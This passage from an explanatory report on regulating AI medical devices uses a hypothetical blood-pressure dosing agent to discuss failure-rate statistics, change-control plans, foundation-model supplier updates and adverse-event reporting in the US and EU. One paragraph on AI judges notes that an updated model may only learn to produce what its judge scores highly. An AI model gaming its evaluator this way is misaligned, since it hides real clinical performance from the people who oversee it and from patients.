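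Innolitics, which said it would comment, is more enthusiastic about the comparison with clinicians. It likes the idea of a common examination that would let reviewers compare products, and it favours lighter requirements before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The Chamber's narrower approach seems safer for deciding what a product may do. A common examination would still be useful for comparing products that do the same task, provided nobody treats a pass as permission for other tasks.

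### How many clean trials are enough

Neither a benchmark nor a clinical study can show that a system never fails. What a clean record can do is put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

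(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. Small studies provide very little evidence about rare events. Even 227 flawless therapy sessions would be compatible with a serious failure rate of up to 1.3%. The approximation is too rough to use for the eight pig gallbladders in the Johns Hopkins experiment, but the exact upper bound on the failure rate there is 31%.

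A failure rate of at most one in 10,000 is a reasonable requirement for the blood-pressure agent. If the agent makes 5,000 dose changes a month, that rate would still mean one dangerous dose every two months on average. IDx-DR needed far fewer trials because its makers were measuring a much more common error, a missed diagnosis in about one affected patient in eight.

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but repeated actions on one patient are not. The patient's kidneys, other drugs and faulty blood pressure cuff are the same each time. If the agent handles the patient correctly in January, it will probably do so in February, so the second success adds little information. Statisticians often approximate the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the actual number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of actions per patient and *r* is the correlation between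 outcomes for the same patient.

Suppose the company tests 30,000 actions on 3,000 patients, ten for each:

| Correlation within a patient | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 15,800 | about 1 in 5,300 |
| 0.5 | about 5,500 | about 1 in 1,800 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The special controls that followed IDx-DR address this mistake by forbidding manufacturers to assume, without adequate justification, that several samples from one patient are independent. The IDx-DR trial avoided the problem by giving each patient one result, based on the worse eye.

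Testing a system on more patients helps only if they include unusual cases. Lithium, a psychiatric drug, can reach toxic levels when a patient starts certain blood-pressure drugs. If one patient in 1,000 takes lithium, a test on 30,000 patients would include about 30 who do. Even if the system made no errors on those 30, its failure rate for lithium patients could still be nearly 10%. The company should therefore recruit or simulate many more of these patients than a random sample would include, and report their results separately.

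Simulated patients make it practical to run 30,000 trials, but they reveal only the failures that the simulation can produce. Clinicians would need 2,500 hours to review 30,000 real dose decisions at five minutes each. A language model could do much of the judging, but it would miss some failures. If it caught 90% of them, the company would need about 33,000 trials with no detected failures to support the same claim.

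A sensible programme for the agent would use simulation to find failures, shadow deployment to test dose choices on real readings, and a prospective study to learn whether patients' blood pressure improves. The last evidence could come from a staged release in which physicians review the early cases, as Utah requires in its trial of AI prescribing.

### Conformity assessment in Europe

European law has no close counterpart to the 510(k). A manufacturer must write a clinical evaluation, which for software covers whether the output is linked to the medical condition, whether the software processes its inputs accurately, and whether it achieves its purpose in the intended patients. The manufacturer may rely on data from an equivalent device, but it must show technical, biological and clinical equivalence and have sufficient access to that device's data, which a competitor has little reason to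 grant.

The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its technical files. It examines the file for every class III product, but for class IIb, where the agent's autonomous dose changes probably belong, it need only examine the file for one representative product in each group. The difference matters less to a start-up with only one product, because the notified body will examine that product's file either way.

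The AI Act adds duties for devices that count as high-risk. The manufacturer must manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of its training and test data, keep automatic logs, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also design the product so that people can oversee it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. A clinic must be able to see what the agent is doing and intervene, but a physician doesn't have to approve every dose. The notified body checks that the manufacturer has met these duties as part of the device assessment, so the manufacturer doesn't need a second certificate.

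The 2026 amendment postponed these duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, eight months after the new date for high-risk systems that are not part of regulated products. A device already on the market by 2 August 2028 is exempt from most of these duties until its design changes significantly. Two other parts of the Act already apply. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and since August 2026 providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

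The timetable could change again, because the Commission's pending proposal to revise device law would also stop most high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. Manufacturers would still be unwise to drop their preparations, since device law requires much of the same evidence on risk and performance.

### The UK's AI Airlock

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has been more experimental. In 2024 it launched the AI Airlock, a *regulatory sandbox*, where companies and regulators work through difficult products together under controlled conditions. The first group included software that uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national guidelines, and a Philips project on drafting the summaries of radiology reports. A second group followed in 2025.

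Participants study problems such as how to detect invented statements, how to explain an output to a clinician, and how to monitor performance after release. Taking part does not authorise a product, so the company still needs a UK or European conformity mark before it can sell the device. By contrast, a company in the American TEMPO pilot may supply its device to patients while it gathers evidence.

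The Airlock would suit the blood-pressure agent early on, before its maker pays for large trials. The company and the regulator could agree on which dose errors count as failures, which patients the tests must include, and how accurate an automated judge has to be. Without that agreement, the company might complete 30,000 trials and then find that the regulator disagrees with its definition of a failure.

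## Controlling changes after a system is authorised

The evidence for a device covers the version the manufacturer tested. The Congressional Research Service points out that, under US device law, regulators evaluate a product at one point in time and assume it will stay largely the same in use. That assumption suits a pacemaker better than the blood-pressure agent, whose performance can change for four reasons.

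| Kind of change | Example for the blood-pressure agent | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's update | The maker rewrites the instructions that tell the model when to ask about dizziness | The manufacturer |
| Learning in use | The agent alters how it chooses doses after seeing how earlier patients responded | Nobody; it happens automatically |
| Supplier's update | The developer of the foundation model replaces it | The supplier, perhaps without notice |
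| Shift in patients or practice | The clinics enrol patients on dialysis, or a new guideline lowers the blood-pressure target | Nobody connected with the product |

A manufacturer can change a generative product without altering the model. Hall Render lists prompts, guardrails, the user interface and document retrieval among the parts that may change.

A shift in patients or practice is the easiest change to miss, because the software stays the same. A specialist quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) gives the example of emergency departments, whose patients differ from those they saw before COVID-19. Lenz notes a gap in the FDA's quality rules. Manufacturers must verify a product again after changing its design, but performance can also drift without a design change, which only routine monitoring would reveal.

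### When a change needs a new application

In its clearance letter for UpDoc, the insulin-dosing app, the FDA (2025) restated the general rule that a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer makes this judgement first, and must review and document even the changes that need no application. If it fails to file a required application, the device is legally adulterated and misbranded. For a product with premarket approval, the manufacturer generally files a supplement.

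"Could significantly affect" is a low threshold for a model that chooses doses, since almost any retraining might meet it. A company that had to file each time would probably improve its product less often.

### The predetermined change control plan

Congress provided an alternative in December 2022. Section 515C, which it added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, exempts changes made under an authorised plan from a new application. According to Covington, the FDA had accepted a few such plans as early as 2020, before it had explicit authority to do so. Section 515C also allows only the version the FDA reviewed to serve as a predicate in 510(k)s for other products, including those of competitors.

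The FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding and covers the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes. The FDA has not yet finalised separate guidance on change control plans for devices in general. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists that guidance among the agency's priorities for 2026.

A plan has three parts:

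1. *The planned modifications.* The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining on scans from a new type of scanner.
2. *The modification protocol.* For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
3. *The impact assessment.* The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

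The FDA reviews the plan as part of the marketing application. The manufacturer can later make a listed change and run the protocol, but can release the update under the plan only if it passes.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The update followed a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The retrained version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in particular groups of patients.

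The comparison with the old version is an important safeguard. Suppose a device needed 85% sensitivity for authorisation and achieved 95%. An update that achieved 86% would still meet the original target, but it would miss nearly three times as many cases as the old version.

### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan, though estimates of the share vary. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%.

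A third count makes the first look too low. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that in 2025 the FDA cleared 22 radiology AI devices with plans. Adding the 28 from 2024 gives 50, more than the first count's total for three years. The studies may define AI devices differently, but the FDA's records are also inconsistent. For 9 of the 34 radiology AI devices with plans, the agency's database did not match its summary of the individual device.

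The public summaries often leave out important details. According to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements, the three parts of the plan and a way of notifying users, and found that 72% reported all four. The radiology review found no summary that specified how far performance would have to fall before the manufacturer retrained the software. A hospital that wants this threshold should ask for the protocol before it buys the device.

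It should also ask how it will learn of an update. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% announced updates through changes to the label or instructions and only 30% through direct correspondence, though many used more than one method. A busy clinician could easily miss a revised instruction leaflet.

### What UpDoc's plan covers

The FDA's public summary describes five kinds of change that UpDoc's maker may introduce:

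- revised default settings and clinical definitions, if the clinical decision logic stays the same
- additional insulin products
- more dosing options within the cleared logic
- improvements to the interface that leave safety-critical tasks unchanged
- new ways of entering data, if the type and quality of the data stay the same

Each change must pass tests with criteria set in advance, but the summary does not include the criteria. It also does not cover replacing the language model that talks to patients. Such a replacement would be hard to justify as an interface improvement or a new way of entering data, because a model that misrecognises a spoken glucose reading affects a safety-critical task. Unless the full plan covers the replacement, the company would have to decide under the general rule whether it needs a new 510(k).

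### Learning from new data in use

The FDA does not appear to have authorised any device that keeps retraining itself in use without a separate release for each version. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says only that most use fixed algorithms.

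A locked algorithm can still respond to new data. UpDoc recommends a different dose when a patient's readings change, but it applies the same rule each time. An algorithm that learned continuously would change its rule as it received new data.

*Predetermined Change Control Plans* says that change plans exploit the benefits of systems that learn continuously. In the Fibresolve case, however, the developers retrained the software, froze it and tested it before release. Section 515C does not forbid a plan for automatic updates, but the manufacturer would have to show that the automatic tests were good enough to replace this process.

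That would be difficult for the blood-pressure agent. If its dosing changed every day, reviewers would need new test results every day. And if physicians approved nearly every dose it proposed because they were short of time, training it on those approvals would reinforce its existing habits, including the bad ones.

AI agents can also change without retraining, for instance by storing notes about past cases and consulting them later. A manufacturer that calls its model locked should say whether the agent's memory is locked too. One lawyer told Managed Healthcare Executive that an agent approved in January might operate quite differently by July. If such a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer would probably be breaking the law by allowing it without a suitable plan or a new application.

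### Updates by the foundation model's supplier

The general rule on new applications depends on the manufacturer knowing about a change before it happens. The manufacturer may not know if the device sends each request to a model on a supplier's servers, because the supplier could replace the model without warning. The manufacturer might then find out only when patients start receiving different answers.

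In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such updates and mentions contracts and technical controls. A contract can require the supplier to give notice and keep the old version available. As a technical control, the manufacturer could run the same few hundred test cases every night and investigate when the results change. This would catch a large change quickly but could easily miss a small one.

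The paper also suggests a *foundation model device master file*, a confidential file that a developer could choose to submit to the FDA about its model. A device manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own application, with the developer's permission. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to how the FDA handles drug capsules. A capsule maker may want to keep the capsule's ingredients secret from the drug company, but the FDA needs to know them.

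According to Hall Render, a file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on health care tests and the developer's commitments about updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

The proposal would help reviewers more than manufacturers. The FDA might learn from the file that a model handles drug names badly, but a company building a dosing product on that model could not see this information. The file would go out of date whenever the model changed, unless the developer updated it. Because filing would be voluntary, a developer with few medical customers might not file. For the blood-pressure agent, a contract that fixes the model version would be more useful than the file.

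The FDA has not decided how strictly to control changes to generative devices. Arnold & Porter reports that the options range from documenting a change in the manufacturer's quality system to obtaining authorisation first. The FDA suggests that manufacturers could repeat the tests from the original competency assessment and compare the results. It also acknowledges that they may struggle to specify changes to generative AI in advance, as a change plan requires.

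### The European rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. This requirement applies to medical devices from August 2028.

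Article 43(4) makes an allowance for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. This resembles an American change plan. The allowance mentions only systems that continue to learn, but the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) also excludes planned changes, so a manufacturer that retrains its software by hand can probably rely on that definition.

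The Medical Device Regulation separately requires the notified body to approve changes to an approved device that could affect its safety or performance, and it has no equivalent of the AI Act's Article 43(4). A planned update could therefore satisfy the AI Act and still need approval as a device change. EU guidance discusses how to assess changes under both laws, as *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) notes, but methods for assessing changes to AI agents remain unsettled.

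European law is also unclear about updates that the manufacturer did not make. Khan and Saeed point out that a foundation model's developer can alter clinically relevant behaviour without any action by the clinic. The definition of substantial modification does not depend on who made the change. On a literal reading, a supplier's unannounced update could mean that the device needs a new assessment before its manufacturer knows about the update. A clinic that replaced the model could take on the manufacturer's duties under Article 25.

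### How practitioners change

A physician can read a new guideline and prescribe differently the next day without asking or telling the medical board. Most US states require continuing education for licence renewal. California, for example, requires 50 hours every two years. Private specialty boards, which certify physicians in particular fields, also reassess them periodically. This recertification is separate from the licence, though many hospitals ask for it.

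These checks are fairly weak. Hours of education are a record of attendance and don't measure whether a physician's patients did better. Regulators accept this partly because they assume that people change gradually and keep most of their old skills. A physician who learns about a new drug does not usually forget how to read a potassium result. Colleagues may also notice if a physician's work deteriorates, and the mistakes affect only that physician's patients.

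None of this holds when a supplier replaces a model overnight. The new model may answer medical questions better than the old one but be worse at detecting when a patient has typed an impossible reading. It begins treating all 10,000 patients at once, and the old model's good record is little evidence of how it will perform. The change is more like a new physician taking over the whole practice. A hospital would assess the new physician's own competence before granting privileges, regardless of how good the previous one was.

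### When the blood-pressure agent's supplier replaces the model

Suppose the supplier announces that it will replace the agent's foundation model in 90 days. In earlier tests, physicians judged 95% of the agent's dose decisions correct. The agent's maker wants to know whether the new model lowers that rate to 92%. At 5,000 dose changes a month, such a drop would mean 400 wrong decisions a month instead of 250, though most would probably be minor.

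The maker chooses a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If the two versions are equally good, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a fall. If the new version really is at 92%, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of cases needed for each version is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08] / (0.95 − 0.92)² ≈ 830

The first two numbers are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. At five minutes per decision, physicians would need about 140 hours to judge 830 cases for each version. They could save time if both versions handled the same cases. If only the old version were right in 4% of cases and only the new version in 1%, about 340 cases would be enough, because differences between patients would no longer affect the comparison, which would depend on the cases where only one version is right.

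If release depended on this test, a maker would be more likely to get a worse version released by testing fewer cases. With only 100 cases per version, the test would miss the fall to 92% almost four times out of five, and the maker could truthfully report that it had found no significant decline. A *non-inferiority test* avoids this by requiring evidence that any decline is smaller than a chosen margin. If the margin is three percentage points and both versions are in fact 95% correct, the maker would need about 650 separate cases for each version.

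The maker might use another language model to judge the decisions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans calls for justified reference standards and test data kept separate from development, but sets no accuracy threshold for AI judges. The paper proposes an independent clinical evaluation when a maker has used an AI judge to select an update. This is sensible, because a model that scores well with one judge may only have learned to produce what that judge scores highly.

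Even 830 good decisions would provide little evidence about rare, dangerous errors. The 30,000 failure-free trials that supported a failure rate below one in 10,000 were run on the old model, so the maker should repeat the simulated ones on the new model and add cases aimed at its likely weaknesses.

While it does this, the maker should keep the old version running. Staying on one version is the best immediate choice, but it works only temporarily, because suppliers eventually retire old models and may stop fixing their security flaws. A maker that runs its own copy of a model avoids forced replacement but must maintain the model itself.

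Whether the maker can use a change plan depends on what the model does. If conventional code calculates the dose and the model only talks to patients, a plan could reasonably allow a replacement that records readings accurately and recognises emergencies as well as the old model did. The FDA would have to agree to this in advance, and UpDoc's public summary offers no clear precedent. If the model chooses the dose, the maker should file a new submission, because a plan that allowed any future model to take over treatment would leave the FDA with little idea of what it had authorised.

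An FDA decision may take longer than the supplier's notice period. For the second quarter of 2026, Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* reports median times of 29 and 170.5 days for different routes, and says that a De Novo decision can take more than a year. The shorter time may reflect the Special 510(k), a quicker route for some changes to a manufacturer's own device, but the maker cannot count on qualifying for it when the model chooses treatment. If the decision took 170 days, the maker would receive it about 80 days after the supplier withdrew the old model, even if it filed on the day the withdrawal was announced.

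The maker should therefore negotiate at least a year's notice before it builds the product. Without that notice, the clinics would have to switch off the dosing function until the FDA decided, and physicians would have to make the 5,000 monthly dose decisions themselves. The clinics should arrange this physician cover in advance.

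## Finding and reporting failures in use

Testing before release and after updates finds only the failures that somebody thought to test for, so patients and clinicians discover the rest. Reporting systems for both products and practitioners depend mainly on someone noticing a problem and telling the authorities.

### The US reporting procedure

A manufacturer must report to the FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause either one if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives manufacturers 30 calendar days to report after learning of the event. The limit is five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has designated that kind of event for faster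 reporting.

Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer alone if they know who it is. They need not report malfunctions, and a physician's office has no duty to report anything. The clinics that use the blood-pressure agent therefore have no reporting duty if they count as physicians' offices.

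Under the federal regulation, a manufacturer's 30 days to report an event start when an employee becomes aware of it. An agent's logs may contain every wrong dose it gave, but arguably the 30 days do not start until an employee reads them. If so, manufacturers have an incentive not to check the logs, since they don't have to report events they never discover.

Manufacturers must evaluate every complaint to see whether it must be reported to the regulator. A complaint can be any written, electronic or oral communication alleging that a device is unsafe or performs badly. A patient who types "you told me to take two and I fainted" has probably made one, even though only the agent received it. The agent might apologise and continue without passing the message on, so its maker should search conversations for messages like this.

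Reports go into a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. More than 95% come from manufacturers, according to RAPS. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for all its products, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which was due to replace MAUDE in May. The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in August, so a search for reports on a device should cover both systems. The new system changes how people search reports and how quickly the FDA publishes them. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that it does not change who must report.

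A report does not oblige the manufacturer to change the product. If the manufacturer does correct or remove a device to reduce a risk to health, it must generally tell the FDA within ten working days. The FDA calls many such actions recalls even when nothing is returned, as with a software patch. Most recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one if the company fails to act, as RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* explains. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, from a think tank critical of the agency, argues that the FDA rarely does so.

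Recalling software can be fast. The maker of the blood-pressure agent could switch off its dosing function for all 10,000 patients within minutes, but someone would still have to phone the patients who had already received a wrong dose.

### European deadlines

Europe's Medical Device Regulation sets shorter deadlines. It requires manufacturers to report *serious incidents*, which include malfunctions that might have directly or indirectly led to death or a serious deterioration in health.

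| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if the deterioration was unanticipated |
| Malfunction that could have caused serious harm | 30 days | 15 days |
| Urgent threat to public health | 5 working days | 2 days |

The European rules also require *trend reporting*. A manufacturer must report any statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This suits software because a model that becomes slightly worse for thousands of patients may never cause one dramatic event. But the manufacturer has to notice the trend first, and it decides in advance what counts as a significant rise.

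Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, within ten if someone has died, and within two for certain widespread or critical events. For medical devices, the Act limits this duty to breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. The agent's maker would report a wrong dose only under device law, but might have to report under both laws if the agent systematically undertreated patients from one ethnic group. The AI Act's rule will probably matter for devices only from August 2028, when the high-risk duties start to apply to them.

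### Reports on surgical robots

Surgical robots have the longest record of any machine that does part of a clinician's work. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used language-processing software to extract MAUDE reports from 2000 to 2013 on robots for minimally invasive surgery, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions, from about 1.75 million operations. The data are old, but the July 2026 review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* still treats them as the most comprehensive available.

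Most of the common problems were physical. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in 14.7% of the reports, and instruments sparked or had damaged tip covers in 10.5%. System errors occurred in only 5% but were more disruptive, and surgeons switched to another technique in over 60% of those cases.

These figures are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Hospitals that published their own records found malfunctions in an average of 3% of robotic operations, about six times the rate in MAUDE. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore treat their MAUDE-based rates as lower bounds.

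Report counts can also rise because reporting habits change. Reports about robotic surgery rose from about 550 per 100,000 operations in 2004 to 2011 to about 1,000 in 2013. Much of that increase probably came from changes in reporting rather than more failures. The manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery in early 2013. The rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed roughly constant from 2007, at 83 per 100,000 operations.

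The reports also don't usually establish the cause. Of 86 deaths reported up to 2012, half were attributed to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by the surgical team, while 31% of the reports gave no usable cause. Device malfunctions were involved in 62% of the injury reports from the same period, but even in those cases, closer reviews tended to find several causes at once, such as a failed component and a team with no training in how to respond.

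### Reports on AI devices

The record for AI devices is much thinner. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to just 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of them: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose meter that works with a smartphone app. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and nobody knows how often people used each device, so the counts don't show that these two products are the worst.

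The individual reports often lack basic information. None gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with about 22% for devices in general. The two deaths in the sample both involved users of the glucose meter, and the family members who reported them did not link them to the device. A regulator who reviewed products in order of report count would have reached the platform for monitoring patients remotely almost last, because it had only two reports, both classed as malfunctions. Yet in each case an emergency alert had failed to reach the intended person.

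Reports also arrive late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million manufacturer reports on all kinds of device from late 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% within 30 days and 9% after more than six months. Many of the rest had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports.

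Some reports combine many events. The FDA had said it was ending these summary reports in 2019, but it continued to allow them through unpublished exemptions. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) covers a November 2026 study, which found that manufacturers had wrongly recorded a single event in 11% of the summary reports, hiding nearly 12,000 events. A separate FDA programme lets manufacturers summarise some malfunctions every quarter, and most AI devices are eligible for it.

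### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are a stronger sign of a problem than reports, since a company has accepted that something needs fixing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls by November 2024. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the proportion for all 510(k) devices.

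Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest this may reflect investor pressure to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more people can find the faults.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives weaker support for a link between validation and recalls. Among the 903 devices studied, companies recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But in the full statistical model, devices whose clinical evidence was not publicly reported had a recall hazard 1.39 times as high, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. Problems with how people used a device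 were more strongly associated with recall, at 3.33 times the hazard, though that interval was also wide.

Of the 43 recalled devices in their data, 22 had no matching problem report in either MAUDE or the safety notices of 18 European countries. The search relied on product and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some reports. Even so, about half the recalls seem to have happened without an earlier public report, which suggests that companies found many of the faults in other ways.

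### The TruDi navigation system

The case of TruDi shows how hard it is to tell from reports whether AI caused an injury. Surgeons use the system to see where their instruments are inside a patient's sinuses, which lie close to the brain and major arteries. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the software. Reuters investigated the results in February 2026, and Tuoi Tre News republished the article as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

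Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 in the four years after it. At least ten of the later reports involved injuries. Some said the system had misled surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients had strokes after damage to an artery.

According to Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking its AI to injuries. Some patients have sued and allege that Acclarent lowered its safety standards.

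The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, so use would need to have grown ninefold for volume alone to explain the increase. That is possible for a new product, and publicity and lawsuits can also prompt reports. The public records don't include the number of operations, and they generally don't establish whether the machine-learning function caused the wrong position. Integra is therefore right that the reports don't prove causation, but they do justify an investigation. Integra's answer would be more persuasive if it published error rates from the navigation logs with and without the AI function.

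Reuters also counted at least 1,401 FDA reports involving AI devices, of which at least 115 mentioned software or algorithms. In the other reports, more than 90% of the total, AI may have had nothing to do with the event, or its role may have gone unreported.

### Broken parts and wrong judgements

The reporting system works best when part of a device breaks. For example, a nurse finds a metal fragment, the hospital returns the instrument, and an engineer examines it. The report covers one device, one date and a fault that everyone recognises.

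The FDA's problem codes reflect this history. In openFDA's counts for April to August 2026, the most common code, used about 173,000 times, was for implants that had failed to fuse with bone. "Computer Software Problem" was used about 12,000 times. More than 15,000 times, reporters chose a code meaning that no appropriate term was available. The second most common code covers incorrect or imprecise results. A bad dose recommendation could be reported under that code, but it would be grouped with 157,000 reports that include faulty glucose readings.

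A wrong judgement is harder to recognise. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction may still be correct, because one in five patients given it should be healthy. If the software gives the same prediction to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is plainly malfunctioning, but a system built from reports about individual patients will miss this because no single case shows it.

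Missed diagnoses can also take a long time to discover. A patient whom the software wrongly clears goes home and may learn of the disease a year later, from another clinic that doesn't know about the software.

An agent can also cause harm through a chain of small errors. Suppose the blood-pressure agent is treating a patient whose cuff is too small and reads eight points too high. The agent raises the dose, as its rule requires. It also orders a blood test, but the laboratory rejects the order and the agent records it as pending. The patient mentions feeling tired, which the agent attributes to poor sleep. Three weeks later the patient faints in the shower and breaks a wrist, and the emergency department records a fall. Each step looks defensible or trivial, the emergency physician has no reason to suspect software, and the agent's maker is never told about the injury.

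Clinicians often fail to report the adverse events they notice. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. These averages are rough because the surveys varied greatly. *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* lists uncertainty about what counts as an event, fear of blame and unfamiliar procedures among the likely reasons. An agent adds to the uncertainty about what counts, since few physicians would think of an unwise dose as a device malfunction.

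Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also submit quarterly reports on changes in their training data, patients and performance. These reports would help with gradual decline but not with the broken wrist, which somebody can find only by tracing the patient's outcome back through the agent's records.

### Complaints and discipline against practitioners

The system for practitioners handles bad judgement better than the system for devices. When a patient, colleague or hospital complains about a physician, the state board can obtain the medical records and ask another physician whether the care was reasonable, without anyone having to show that a part failed. The reviewer can consider a series of small decisions together, including any the physician failed to make.

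The National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential federal database, links reports of failures to individual practitioners. Insurers must report malpractice payments made on behalf of a practitioner. Medical boards must report disciplinary actions, and hospitals must report actions on professional conduct or competence that restrict a physician's privileges for more than 30 days. Hospitals must check the database when a physician applies for privileges and every two years afterwards, but the public cannot look up individual physicians.

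The National Practitioner Data Bank can reveal patterns that no single employer would notice. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) used it to show that about 1% of US physicians accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims over ten years. MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports for medical devices, cannot support a similar analysis of AI products because it does not record how many patients each product treated.

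But boards take no action in many serious cases. The advocacy group Public Citizen examined 10,672 physicians against whom hospitals had reported actions on their privileges between 1990 and 2009, and found that boards had taken no action against the licences of 55%. These data are old, and some of the hospital actions may not have justified discipline. Still, each physician had already lost privileges or had them restricted, so one would expect boards to have acted against most of them.

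Many problems never reach a board. In a survey by DesRoches and colleagues (2010), 17% of US physicians knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague in their own workplace, and a third of those had not reported the most recent case. Hospitals can also avoid filing a report by keeping a suspension to 30 days or less.

A regulator that wanted to borrow from this system for AI agents would do better to choose peer review than complaints. A physician who reads the agent's full record for one patient can judge whether the care was reasonable without waiting for someone to complain.

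### How many of the agent's errors would come to light

Suppose the blood-pressure agent takes 100,000 actions a month and makes one serious error per 10,000 actions. It then makes ten serious errors a month. If patients and clinicians report 5% of them, the maker receives one report every two months on average.

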